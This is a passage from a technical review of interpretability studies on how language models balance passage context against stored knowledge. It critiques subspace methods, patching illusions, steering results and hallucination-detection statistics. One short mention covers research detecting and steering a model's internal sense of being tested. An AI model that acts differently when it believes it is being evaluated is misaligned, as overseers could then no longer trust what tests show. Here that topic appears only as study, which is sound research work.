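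Islam and colleagues first checked how well a single direction separates answers in which the two sources support, complement or conflict with each other. For every dataset and model, the three groups' components along that direction overlapped heavily and averaged close to zero. They had expected this where both sources contribute, but were surprised to find it in conflicts too. They conclude that most of the relevant information lies outside the single direction. However, an average can also be close to zero because positive and negative components cancel.

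Their other measure, cumulative explained variance, asks how much of the variation among the answer states fits into a given number of dimensions:

EV(r) = (σ₁² + … + σ_r²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_d²)

The σs are singular values, ordered from largest to smallest. Each measures how strongly the states extend along one of d perpendicular directions. If the only nonzero values were 4 and 3, one dimension would explain 16/25, or 64%, of the variation, and two would explain all of it. Islam and colleagues report that the figure reached 1.0 at rank 2 for all three models and all four datasets. They take this as evidence that two dimensions are sufficient, though the formula includes all variation among the states, whatever its cause.

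On the two directions, Llama's answers had larger context scores for both versions of Fakepedia and larger stored-knowledge scores for StrategyQA and OpenBookQA. Conflicts are the most common type of case in Fakepedia, so Islam and colleagues conclude that models lean toward the context when the sources conflict and toward stored knowledge when they agree. This fits how most models behave when given fluent false passages. But the datasets also differ in subject, question style and how useful the passage is, so the difference in scores is only indirect evidence about the effect of conflict.

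A smaller test varied how much of the passage the model could see:

| Passage in the prompt | Stored-knowledge score | Context score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| First 50 tokens | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Whole passage | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The context score rises as it should, and in the last row both scores are high, a result that a single scale cannot represent. In the first row, however, the context score is 0.24 even though there is no context. The score therefore has a substantial background level, and a low score is not evidence that the model used the passage.

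The directions were also fairly stable. When Islam and colleagues learned them again from paraphrased prompts, the new subspaces had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the originals. Changing the word order gave 0.89. They also trained on StrategyQA and report average similarities above 0.9 for each direction. They describe this in the appendix as a test across resampled data, so it may show agreement between samples of StrategyQA rather than between two datasets. The method forces the context and stored-knowledge directions to be perpendicular, so the reported lack of overlap between them in every sample is not a finding about the model.

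The latest version of the paper, revised in 2026, includes a steering test in which Islam and colleagues set the two components while the model ran and checked whether it gave the answer that the matching instruction produces. It did in about 83% to 96% of cases. This is the best evidence that the directions affect the model's answers and don't merely reflect them. It is weaker evidence that the model needs two directions, since a single direction could also have three settings, one for context, one for stored knowledge and one in between.

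Steering along a single direction can also increase the use of context without damaging recall. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) studied a small Qwen2.5 model on passages that contradicted its stored answers. They took the difference between its average hidden state when it followed the passage and its average when it gave the stored answer. Adding this direction made the model follow the passage 56.9% of the time, compared with 46.0% for a random direction of the same size, and had little effect on its answers without a passage. Intact recall is therefore not evidence that stored knowledge has its own direction.

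### Finding subspaces without labels

Islam and colleagues looked for a context direction and a stored-knowledge direction, so their method was bound to return one of each. Stronger support would come from a method that finds the separation without any information about the two sources. Huang and Hahn (2026) provide such a method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*.

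NDM assumes that a hidden state holds several variables at once, such as the current word, its position and the topic. Each variable has only one value at a time. For example, the previous word cannot be both "the" and "under". Huang and Hahn expect a model to store the possible values of one variable in the same subspace, where they rarely interfere because they never occur together. Values of different variables do occur together, so storing the variables in perpendicular subspaces would reduce interference.

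If two variables can each be 0 or 1 and are stored along the two axes of a plane, the possible hidden states are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Along either axis, every state shares its value with another state, so the distance to its nearest neighbour is 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees mixes the variables. Along the first new axis, the four states fall at 0, 0.71, 0.71 and 1.41. Along the second, they fall at 0, 0.71, −0.71 and 0. Each state's nearest neighbour is now 0.71 away along one of the axes, so the wrong axes make neighbours farther apart.

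NDM looks for the rotation that makes these distances as small as possible. It multiplies every hidden state by a rotation matrix R, divides the resulting numbers into subspaces, and minimises

(1/N) Σ_s Σ_n distance(state n, its nearest neighbour in subspace s)

where N is the number of hidden states. A rotation leaves distances in the full space unchanged, so the method can reduce the total only by choosing better subspaces.

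Information theory also provides an explanation. Close neighbours in a subspace suggest low entropy, which roughly means that the subspace's values are predictable. The dependence among the subspaces equals the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole space. Rotation does not change the entropy of the whole space, so a rotation that lowers the sum of the separate entropies makes the subspaces more independent.

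NDM determines the number of subspaces during training. It starts with many small subspaces of equal size and regularly measures the mutual information between each pair (how much one subspace reveals about the other). If this value, relative to the pair's size, exceeds a threshold, NDM merges the two and continues training. It stops when no pair exceeds the threshold.

Huang and Hahn first tried this on a toy network that compressed 40 features, in two groups of 20, into 12 dimensions. NDM recovered two six-dimensional subspaces, one for each group. They then tested it on GPT-2 small, where earlier work had established what certain hidden states contain. They patched one subspace at a time and measured how concentrated the effect was, from 0 (spread evenly across subspaces) to nearly 1 (all in one subspace).

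NDM averaged 0.71 at the best of 24 settings, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from sparse-autoencoder features and 0.21 to 0.38 for simpler methods. Its scores fell as low as 0.52 at other settings, so the method works fairly well but isn't reliable at every setting.

### Separate subspaces in a conflict

For larger models, Huang and Hahn used conflicts about Nobel Prize winners. One prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later repeats the sentence up to the word "in". The model can copy "Literature" or recall "Physics". They tested the base versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, using 552 and 719 people whose prizes the models knew, and made two altered versions of each prompt:

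- Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name removes the stored answer, because the model knows nothing about that person. It can still copy "Literature".
- Replacing only the first mention breaks the link to the false statement, because the name in the last sentence no longer matches an earlier one. The model can still recall "Physics".

They then patched one subspace at a time from an altered prompt into the original. If a subspace is used only for stored knowledge, patching it from the first altered prompt should produce more answers from the context, and patching it from the second should change nothing.

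One subspace in the twelfth of Qwen's 28 layers behaved this way. Patching it from the prompt that uses the invented name throughout raised the rate of context answers from about 60% to 100%. Patching it from the other altered prompt left the rate of stored answers unchanged. Another subspace mattered mainly for the context answer. Gemma also had subspaces with a strong effect in one test and almost none in the other. When Huang and Hahn divided the same layers by random rotations or by directions of greatest variance, subspaces that mattered in one test tended to matter in the other too.

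This is good evidence that the two sources partly use separate parts of the hidden state, even though NDM received no labels. But of the 1,536 dimensions in Qwen's hidden state, the stored-knowledge subspace has 256 and the context subspace has 64, far more than one direction for each source. Stored knowledge also used a second subspace, which held facts that attention had brought from earlier positions, while the 256-dimensional one seemed to hold facts about the person just named, such as being an economist. Huang and Hahn also chose the best of several settings for each model, which may make the separation look cleaner than it usually is.

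They say that the subspaces "mediate" the use of a source and don't necessarily encode its content. The context subspace might, for example, hold a signal that a name has appeared before, which the model needs to find the false statement. They also suggest that the separation may exist only in the middle layers. By the later layers, the model may have resolved the conflict and stored the result in one subspace. If so, the same model could have separate subspaces and a single switch at different depths.

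### When patching creates its own effect

Swapping part of a hidden state can change a model's answer by activating a pathway that the model does not use in normal runs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* demonstrates this risk, which applies to all experiments that make such swaps.

Suppose the first number in a hidden state varies from prompt to prompt but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, but would change the output if it were anything else. The normal states are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Replacing the component of (2, 0) along the direction (0.6, 0.8) with that of (−2, 0) gives (0.56, −1.92). The second number is no longer 0, so the output changes, and the direction appears to control it even though variation along that direction has no effect in normal use.

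Huang and Hahn argue that NDM largely avoids this illusion. They say it would not produce such a direction, because the two resulting subspaces would depend heavily on each other, and because its training does not use the effect of patching. The directions learned by Islam and colleagues and by Minder and colleagues are less protected, because training selected them for their effect on the answer. However, both groups patched the residual stream, where the illusion is less likely than inside a single component.

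### Disrupting context without improving recall

Another test for separation is to damage the use of one source and see what happens to the other. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, did this with "dark" directions, which the unembedding matrix maps to almost nothing but later layers can still use. In layers 20 to 23 of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, they took the 205 darkest of 4,096 directions and shuffled the components along them across the token positions in a prompt. They left the first token unchanged because models are known to use dark directions there for another purpose.

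As a control, they shuffled a different set of directions that damaged ordinary text prediction by the same amount. The table shows how often each model preferred the required answer. For NQ-Swap and ConflictQA, this is the false answer given in the passage. The other three sets consist of yes-or-no questions with no passage.

| Model | Test | Unmodified | Dark directions shuffled | Control shuffled |
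|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | NQ-Swap | 88% | 22% | 81% |
| | ConflictQA | 98% | 54% | 99% |
| | Cities | 100% | 99% | 83% |
| | Sports | 95% | 93% | 81% |
| | Celebrity | 96% | 95% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Swap | 83% | 65% | 87% |
| | ConflictQA | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| | Cities | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Sports | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| | Celebrity | 96% | 95% | 96% |

The two sources separated clearly in Qwen3. Shuffling the dark components damaged the model's use of context and hardly affected recall, while the control did the opposite. The control result also shows that shuffling can affect the recall questions even though they are short. In Llama, shuffling the dark components had the same effect but more weakly, and the control had little effect on either source.

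The dark subspace seems to help models retrieve earlier text in general, not only facts. When Kuleshova and colleagues gave Qwen3 the same random string of tokens twice in a row, swapping dark components between sequences reduced its accuracy at copying the second half almost to zero.

In the NQ-Swap conflicts, disrupting the dark components made the stored answer and an unrelated wrong answer more probable by almost the same amount. The model lost access to the passage without relying any more on what it had learned in training. This result fits worst with a single scale, because if using less context meant using more stored knowledge, the stored answer should have gained more than the unrelated one.

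## How many dimensions the evidence supports

The many-component view is compatible with either the one-direction or the two-direction view, because it concerns which parts of the model write to the residual stream. Those other two views do compete, but the evidence for each may come from measuring a different quantity.

### A decision and two amounts

Source selection is a decision, which needs only one number. Contributions are two amounts, and one number can't represent both.

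Suppose a hidden state contains both amounts, and later layers choose an answer by comparing them. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Case | Context | Stored knowledge | Context minus stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict, model answers London | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Conflict, model answers Paris | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Question about Ana, which needs both | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Question that neither source answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

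A researcher who changed only the difference between the two amounts could control the outcome of every conflict, and would conclude that the model has a switch. Measuring both amounts would reveal two contributions. Both conclusions would be right, although the switch doesn't distinguish the last two rows.

If real models work this way, the direction that Minder and colleagues found should lie in the plane that Islam and colleagues found, roughly midway between the context direction and the reverse of the stored-knowledge direction. Neither paper reports the angle, but it would be easy to measure because both groups studied Llama-3.1-8B at similar depths. Minder and colleagues used layer 16, and the patches of Islam and colleagues worked about equally well in layers 13 to 18, with accuracies of 82% to 87%, so the two groups probably weren't looking at different stages of the computation.

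Two findings appear to contradict each other, but this may be because the groups sorted their data differently. Minder and colleagues found clearly different components under the two instructions, while Islam and colleagues found components that averaged close to zero, even in conflicts. Islam and colleagues grouped answers by how the sources were related, so their conflict group could include answers from both sources, whose components could cancel in the average. In the table, the two conflicts average exactly zero even though the difference perfectly predicts the answer. Splitting Islam and colleagues' conflict group by the answer given would show whether their components canceled in this way.

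Some claims do clash:

- **Independence.** On a single scale, less use of context means more use of stored knowledge. With two directions, either can change alone. The shuffling experiment of Kuleshova and colleagues favours independence, since Qwen3 lost access to the passage without relying more on its weights.
- **Questions that need both sources.** Pushing a single scale to either end should harm the answer about Ana. With two directions, it should be possible to strengthen both sources at once.
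- **Other influences on selection.** Minder and colleagues suggest that one direction is fundamental to the choice. Islam and colleagues argue that most of the relevant information lies outside it.

Neither group had an independent measure of how much the passage and the model's weights each contributed to an answer. Both learned their directions from prompts that differed in their instructions. The "stored-knowledge" direction may therefore reflect how strongly the model is following an instruction to ignore the passage, rather than how much of the answer came from its weights.

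### What the rank-2 measurements count

The theorem that a single linear reading cannot determine two contributions extends to every rank. Two readings cannot determine three unknown amounts, so if the strength of the instruction were a third amount, a rank-2 subspace would fail too. We can use the theorem to work out how many readings we need only if we already know how many quantities the model uses.

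As evidence for the number of dimensions, Islam and colleagues report that two dimensions explain all the variance in the whole hidden states at the answer. A researcher could calculate this without learning a subspace, so it doesn't show that the two dimensions with the most variance are the two learned directions. They reject principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions of greatest variance, as a comparison method because those directions may be unrelated to knowledge. The same objection applies to their own measure.

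The formula also exaggerates how few dimensions matter. Let H be a matrix with one hidden state in each row. The usual measure squares the singular values of H. The paper's appendix instead takes the singular values of HHᵀ, which are already the squares of those of H, and squares them again. Suppose H has singular values of 10 and 6, followed by twenty values of 2:

| | Singular value of H | Usual measure | Measure in the appendix |
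|---|---|---|---|
| First direction | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Second direction | 6 | 36 | 1,296 |
| Twenty others | 2 each | 80 in total | 320 in total |
| Share of the first two | | 63% | 97% |

The other twenty directions hold 37% of the variance, but the second squaring reduces their share to 3%. If the published figures follow this definition, a value that rounds to 1.0 at rank 2 is compatible with a lot of variation in other directions. Some variation must exist there, because the same hidden states also have to distinguish between many answers.

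The definition also doesn't subtract the average hidden state. For example, the states (10, 1) and (10, −1) differ only in the second number, but without subtraction the usual formula assigns 99% of the "variance" to the first. A large component shared by all answers could therefore account for one of the two dimensions.

Even with a better formula, variance can be a misleading guide to the number of dimensions. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, studied six properties of a model's situation, such as whether it is being tested and how expert its audience is. They compared hidden states under pairs of prompts that differed in one property. A single direction explained 68% to 97% of the variance in the average differences, which alone would suggest one dimension. But classifiers trained to detect the six properties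 found six nearly perpendicular directions. This doesn't establish that there are six dimensions, because even unrelated directions are usually almost perpendicular in such large spaces.

#### How the scores lose information

For explanations longer than one token, Islam and colleagues convert the two components into shares:

context share = |context component| / (|context component| + |stored component|)

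The stored-knowledge share is 1 minus the context share. Components of 3 and 1 give shares of 75% and 25%, and so do components of 6 and 2. The method measures two numbers but reports only their proportion, which brings back the problem from the theorem.

In the paper's own test with different amounts of context, both scores rose considerably when the model saw the whole passage instead of its first 50 tokens, but the context share would rise only from 47% to 51%. The shares alone don't show that both scores rose, so the original scores are more informative and should appear alongside them.

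Another problem arises if the true directions aren't perpendicular. Suppose they are 60 degrees apart, and the method finds the context direction correctly but forces the other to be perpendicular to it:

- context reading = c + s × cos 60° = c + 0.5s
- stored reading = s × sin 60° = 0.87s

If the model uses no context (c = 0) and its stored knowledge contributes s = 4, the context reading is 2. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the answer drew on the passage.

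The same effect could explain why Islam and colleagues measured a context score of 0.24 with no passage at all, though there are other possible causes. Given the stored-knowledge score of 0.82, a true angle of about 74 degrees between the two directions would be enough to produce that result. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the directions may not be perpendicular, but leave that case to future work because it would complicate the mapping to contributions. The true directions are hard to find, but if they were known, both amounts could be recovered by solving two equations.

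#### What the rank-2 steering leaves open

Islam and colleagues also steered along both directions, which is stronger evidence than the variance measure. They used these settings:

| Intended behaviour | Context | Stored knowledge | Context minus stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the context | 2.50 | 2.00 | +0.50 |
| Use stored knowledge | 1.95 | 2.50 | −0.55 |
| Use both | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0 |

A single scale would require only the last column. A more useful test would keep the difference at zero and compare low values of both, such as 1 and 1, with high values, such as 4 and 4. If only the difference matters, the answers should stay the same.

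The success rates, which count matches with the instructed model's answers, also need a baseline. When the passage and the weights support the same answer, all three instructions may produce it, so even an unsteered model could score well.

### The single direction under the same scrutiny

The evidence for a single direction has a similar gap. Minder and colleagues expected one because their task had two possible outcomes. Their method can learn a subspace of any rank, but they report results only for rank 1. So neither group trained subspaces of several ranks in the same way and compared how well they worked.

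The training data also favored finding a switch between context and stored knowledge. Minder and colleagues learned the direction only from conflicts that the model already answered correctly under both instructions. This is sensible for studying how a successful choice works, but it excludes cases where the model was confused, combined the sources or could use only one of them. Lou and colleagues also filtered their questions.

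Copying is the easiest case for such a switch because, if the passage contains "London", the model only has to choose between two available answers. Minder and colleagues say that more work is needed on cases where the context supplies one step in a longer calculation, and on questions that combine both sources. Their direction may control which answer the model chooses but not how it uses a passage in general.

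The fine-tuned base models present a more direct problem. The transferred direction worked poorly not only in Llama but also in the other two families:

| Fine-tuned base model | Pair accuracy with written instruction | Pair accuracy with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 8% |

Something other than the component along the transferred direction must therefore help these models select a source. The problem also affected one instruct model, Mistral. After fine-tuning with numerical instead of written instructions, it scored 92% when instructed and only 8% when steered.

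Fine-tuning may have moved the switch to a different direction, or spread the choice over several directions. Learning a new direction in each model would help distinguish these explanations. If the new direction worked, the choice could still depend on one number, but the claim that related models share a direction would be weaker.

As with Llama, the steering values for Mistral and Gemma were outside the models' normal ranges. Minder and colleagues set Mistral's component to 5 or −5, although its normal values ran from about −2 to 0.5. For Gemma, they used −100 and 150, compared with a normal range of about −20 to 120. A model's response to such values may not show how it chooses in ordinary use.

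Lou and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that one direction is useful under varied conditions. Without steering, Llama gave the stored answer 33.7% of the time when the conflicting context was weakest (1 on their scale) and 17.1% when it was strongest (8). Steering raised these rates to 56.8% and 47.9%. On hard questions, it raised the rate from 12.4% to 49.8%. We would expect this if evidence from the passage and the steering vector both affected one decision variable.

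Steering toward the context had much less effect when the context was already strong, raising the share of answers that followed it only from 73.5% to 74.8%. Lou and colleagues call the direction a useful "control axis" but say it may not be a complete mechanism. They also note that by focusing on which source the model chooses, they may miss answers that hedge or combine the two. Their results support the idea that one dimension can control many conflicts between context and stored knowledge, but don't show that it contains everything the model needs to handle the two sources.

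### What steering and patching can prove

Steering, like patching, can show that changing a component is enough to change the answer, but not that the component is necessary. To test necessity, an experimenter could keep the written instruction but hold the component at its average value. If the model still followed the instruction, it would have another way to select the source.

Being able to read a property from a direction is even weaker evidence. Li, Bai and colleagues could detect the intended audience's expertise almost perfectly from the hidden states of their largest models, but steering along that direction had almost no effect. A component can therefore track a property that later layers hardly use.

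Steering can also have the opposite of the expected effect. When Li, Bai and colleagues steered two models toward the state associated with being tested, the answers became more informal. Lou and colleagues found that their own direction had little effect on CounterFact in Llama, and they cite work by Tan and colleagues showing that steering vectors can become unreliable when the test data differ from the data used to build them. A vector may fail to transfer because it is a poor estimate of a single direction that does exist, and one that transfers may still contain more than the intended property.

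#### The subspace patching illusion

Even a perfect result can be misleading, because a patch can change the output through a pathway that is inactive in normal runs. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda build such a patch from two perpendicular directions. One, called disconnected, varies between prompts but doesn't affect the output. The other, called dormant, could affect the output but doesn't normally vary. A direction halfway between the two varies between prompts and also affects the output.

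Their example is a network that copies its input. It turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x), then calculates the output as 2 × the second number + the third. Only the third number normally carries information to the output. The table shows what happens when we run the network on 1 and patch in a component from a run on 5:

| Direction patched | New hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
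| (0, 0, 1), the normal route | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, the misleading direction | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both patches produce exactly the right output, so we can't infer from a patch's success which direction the network normally uses. The illusion can also occur in subspaces with more dimensions, so it can affect rank-2 methods too.

Makelov and colleagues look for the illusion by splitting a direction into a part that doesn't affect the output of the next weights and a part that does. They then patch only the second part. If most of the effect disappears, they suspect that the original patch relied on a dormant pathway.

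In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this test can reject a correct direction. In the copying network, the part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8, only 20% of the full change.

However, that result depends on the vector's length. Patching uses the vector once to measure the difference between runs and again to change the hidden state, so its length of 0.447 reduces the effect to 0.447², or 20%. Rescaling the vector to length 1 makes the output 5, which removes the problem here, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make it worse. The misleading direction would then pass too, because the output of this tiny network depends on only one direction. The example is too simple to show whether the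 test works in real models.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger objection to the evidence from GPT-2. In 91.6% of cases, GPT-2 correctly identified which of two people in a sentence receives an object, but patches along the learned directions in the feed-forward layers produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues see this low rate as a failure to find the relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the patches shifted the logits.

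The two groups also disagree about what counts as an explanation. Wu and colleagues regard these pathways as real features of how networks represent information, even when normal runs don't activate them. Makelov and colleagues accept that a network could contain two pathways that normally cancel out, but think it unlikely that so many feed-forward layers would have them. For questions about ordinary source selection, it is safer to test with values that occur in ordinary runs, as Shih and colleagues did.

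#### Why the number depends on linearity

Counting directions also assumes that models store separate quantities along straight lines. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to causal abstraction without this assumption. Causal abstraction is a way of testing whether a network carries out a simpler algorithm. Researchers match each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network, then check that changing the variable and changing the matching part have corresponding effects.

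Sutter and colleagues prove that, under reasonable assumptions, we can match any network to any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complex. In that case, we learn nothing about the network from the test. Most studies avoid this problem by allowing only linear mappings, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require mappings to be linear.

"One dimension" and "two dimensions" have a clear meaning only once we specify what kinds of mapping we allow, because a complicated mapping can pack two amounts into one number. For example, we could write contributions of 3 and 5 as 35 and recover both from the digits. Conversely, a single quantity can need two linear dimensions if it follows a curve. If the model stores a value t as (t, t²), its hidden states span a plane even though only one quantity changes. Islam and colleagues explicitly leave nonlinear interactions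 out of their study.

### Does conflicting context rotate or dilute the hidden state?

*Simulated Adoption* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) examines how the whole hidden state changes when a model accepts a false claim, and compares two explanations. In dilution, the context increases the hidden state's norm, so the normalisation step before the unembedding shrinks the component along the correct answer's unembedding vector. In what the paper calls orthogonal interference, the context adds a vector nearly perpendicular to that unembedding vector, which turns the hidden state away from the correct answer.

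Suppose the original hidden state has length 3 and points toward the correct answer, and the context adds a perpendicular vector of length 4. The new state has length 5, so after normalisation its component toward the correct answer falls from 1 to 3/5. This fits dilution, but the state has also turned by about 53 degrees.

The two explanations overlap. Zhang and Lin show that normalisation removes the effect of changing only the hidden state's length, so any fall in the correct answer's logit must involve a change of direction. It is still worth testing whether the state also becomes longer.

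They tested this with 300 questions from two knowledge tests, adding different false claims to produce 1,500 trials. They kept only the cases where a model first answered correctly and then switched to the false answer:

| Model | Change in length | Cosine between the change and the correct answer's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 2% longer | −0.060 |
| Qwen-3-4B | about 1% shorter | −0.115 |
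| GLM-4-9B | about 6% shorter | −0.146 |

The small changes in length are good evidence against dilution as a general explanation. The evidence that the context leaves the stored answer intact is much weaker. The average cosines are small but clearly negative, so the context does push somewhat against the correct answer. Zhang and Lin interpret cosines near zero as a sign that the context bypasses the correct answer without suppressing it, but a small cosine can still be meaningful in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where the cosine between two random vectors is typically only about 0.016 in size.

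That push also appears to matter, since the cosine explained 90% of the variation in the correct answer's logit loss in Qwen and 87% in GLM. Some of this relationship is built in, because the logit is calculated from the hidden state and the same unembedding vector. Still, the result fits poorly with the idea that the correct answer is merely bypassed.

The study doesn't show how many directions control source selection. Zhang and Lin excluded cases where the model resisted the false claim, so they could not compare resisting the claim with accepting it. They also didn't test whether different questions moved the hidden state in the same direction. A shared direction would be consistent with a single switch. If the direction varied by question, it might mostly reflect the different answers.

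### An experiment that could decide

A fair comparison would train subspaces of rank 1, 2 and 3 with the same model, layer, examples and training procedure. The examples should include conflicts, questions like the one about Ana, and questions where both sources agree. Random subspaces of each rank would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the hidden state. Subspaces trained on shuffled answers would show how much comes from the flexibility of the training method.

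The test should use relations left out of training. For example, researchers might train on capitals and book authors and test on sports and official languages, after checking that the model knows the facts. Higher ranks have an advantage on the training examples because a rank-2 subspace can always include the best rank-1 direction. On new relations, the extra dimension helps only if it captures something general. The researchers should also patch in values from ordinary runs and repeat the training several times.

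Each view predicts a different pattern:

| If the model uses | Conflicts | Questions that need both sources | Moving one source's component |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number for selection only | Rank 1 does as well as ranks 2 and 3 | Pushing toward either source harms the answer | The other source's answer changes in the opposite direction |
| Two separate contributions | Rank 1 may be enough | Rank 2 does better than rank 1, and rank 3 adds little | The other source's answer stays the same |
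| Many directions | Results keep improving with rank | Results keep improving with rank | The effects vary between relations |

The last column needs careful measurement because probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the logits are 12 for London, 10 for Paris and 4 for Madrid, an unrelated wrong answer. Raising London to 14 cuts the probability of Paris from about 12% to 2%, even though its logit hasn't changed. Paris's logit lead over Madrid is the better measure, because it stays at 6. If raising the context component reduces that lead, the component interferes with stored knowledge. Researchers should make the same check in the other direction by changing the stored-knowledge component and measuring London's lead over Madrid.

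The experiment should also take little computing time. Islam and colleagues report that their search for the relevant layers took less than 30 minutes on one graphics processor for 500 examples in Llama or Mistral.

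## How the balance moves through long answers and reasoning chains

Most of the experiments described so far examine the moment when a model gives a short answer. Researchers use "multi-step" for two other kinds of study. In one, they follow a long answer token by token and measure how much the context and the weights each contribute. In the other, they study chains of reasoning in which the model has to combine a fact from the context with one from its weights. Long answers and reasoning chains can each occur without the other, as when a chain ends in a one-word answer.

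### Following an explanation token by token

Islam and colleagues learned their two directions at the one-word answer, then applied them to every token of the explanation that the model writes before it. They tracked the difference between the two shares:

Δ = stored-knowledge share − context share

If the stored-knowledge share is 0.55 and the context share is 0.45, Δ is 0.10. A value of 1 would mean only the stored-knowledge component was present, and −1 would mean only the context component was.

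On all four datasets, Llama-3.1-8B's explanations mostly started closer to the context, then drew on both context and stored knowledge, with a slight lean toward stored knowledge. The balance between them fluctuated more in long explanations. Islam and colleagues think this is because long explanations come from harder questions, where the model has to keep reconciling the two sources. They support this with their finding that the model was also less certain of its next token in longer explanations.

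Both patterns could have simpler causes. An explanation that opens by restating the passage will start close to the context. Few explanations are long, so an average late in the sequence covers fewer of them. If 400 explanations reach token 20 but only 16 reach token 150, random variation in the average is five times as large at token 150.

It is also unclear whether the directions mean the same thing throughout an explanation. When the model gives its answer, swapping a component changes which source it follows. At a word such as "the", which comes from neither source, the two shares still add up to 1, but the components may reflect grammar or distance from the passage. A good test would use explanations that mention one name found only in the passage and another the model has to recall. If the directions keep their meaning, the shares should differ at those two names, and swapping the components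 there should change which name the model writes. Islam and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Hallucinations despite a correct passage

A model sometimes contradicts a retrieved passage, or adds claims the passage doesn't support, even when the passage is accurate and relevant. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, looked for the causes of these hallucinations in Llama-2-7B-chat. They used RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked the unsupported parts, and gave each answer two kinds of score.

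The method computes a context score for each attention head at each token the model writes. It finds the 10% of passage tokens that the head attends to most and averages their final-layer hidden states. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and the new token's final-layer hidden state.

The method computes the stored-knowledge score for a feed-forward block by applying the logit lens just before and just after the block, then measuring how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. It uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets are identical.

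In hallucinated answers, 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads had lower average context scores than in truthful ones, and feed-forward blocks in the later layers had higher stored-knowledge scores. Sun and colleagues then added noise to the attention of heads that copy earlier text, and separately amplified the late feed-forward blocks. Each change affected the probability of truthful answers more than the same change to other heads or blocks. The researchers conclude that the model usually attends to the right text but loses the information while writing.

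Sun and colleagues describe the scores as proxies, and the second, the stored-knowledge score, is a rather loose one because it measures how much a block changes the prediction, whichever source the change favours. Suppose the passage says London, and the model gives London 60% and Paris 40% before a block. A block that raises London to 90% scores 0.063, while one that lowers it to 30% scores 0.046, so the block that favours the passage gets the higher stored-knowledge score. This is a concern because the ParamMute experiments suggest that late feed-forward blocks also help models read evidence.

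A detector based on such scores may work without measuring which source the model used. *InterpDetect* computes similar scores inside Qwen3-0.6b and uses them to detect hallucinations written by GPT-4.1-mini. Qwen's hidden states can't record what happened inside GPT-4.1-mini, so the signal must come from how the finished text relates to the passage. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) also say that earlier detectors based on internal states have limited accuracy. *FACTUM* disputes the idea that false citations in long answers arise simply because models rely too much on stored knowledge.

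#### How large the difference is

Islam and colleagues measured RAGTruth answers with their two directions. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Answers | Context component | Stored-knowledge component | Stored-knowledge share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 1.86 | 2.23 | 0.54 |
| Others | 1.94 | 2.09 | 0.51 |

The difference is in the direction ReDeEP would predict, but it is only three percentage points, which makes it hard to justify the claim by Islam and colleagues that hallucinated answers align "strongly" with stored knowledge. They also don't report how much individual answers vary, so the averages can't show how well the share would identify a hallucination.

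They then tried to reduce hallucinations by steering at every token. They set the stored-knowledge component to 2.1, the context component to 1.94, or both, which are roughly the averages for the other answers. Llama-3.1-70B judged the results for 450 examples. The last column of the table applies an ordinary two-sample test of proportions to the published counts:

| Steering | Hallucinated answers | Published p-value | Recomputed p-value |
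|---|---|---|---|
| None | 243 of 450 | | |
| Lower stored knowledge | 202 of 450 | below 0.0001 | 0.006 |
| Raise context | 221 of 450 | 0.048 | 0.14 |
| Both | 193 of 450 | below 0.0001 | 0.001 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if steering had no effect. The published p-values are supposed to come from Fisher's exact test, but they don't seem to follow from the counts, because that test should give values close to those in the last column. The evidence that steering has an effect is still fairly strong for lowering the stored-knowledge component and for changing both components, but weak for raising the context component alone.

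Neither test is ideal, because the same 450 examples appear in every row. A paired test would use only the answers whose verdict changed. Raising the context component reduced hallucinations by a net 22. That would be strong evidence of an effect if 22 answers improved and none got worse, but weak evidence if 80 improved and 58 got worse (p ≈ 0.06). The paper doesn't report these counts. It also has no control that steers along an unrelated direction and disturbs the model by the same amount.

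Sun and colleagues' method for reducing hallucinations strengthens copying heads and weakens late feed-forward blocks. Its answers were better than the original model's in 172 cases, equal in 179 and worse in 99, a net gain of 73. Islam and colleagues compare this with their own reduction of 50, but the figures measure different things. The 73 comes from a judge's preferences between two answers, while the 50 is the drop in the number of answers a judge called hallucinated.

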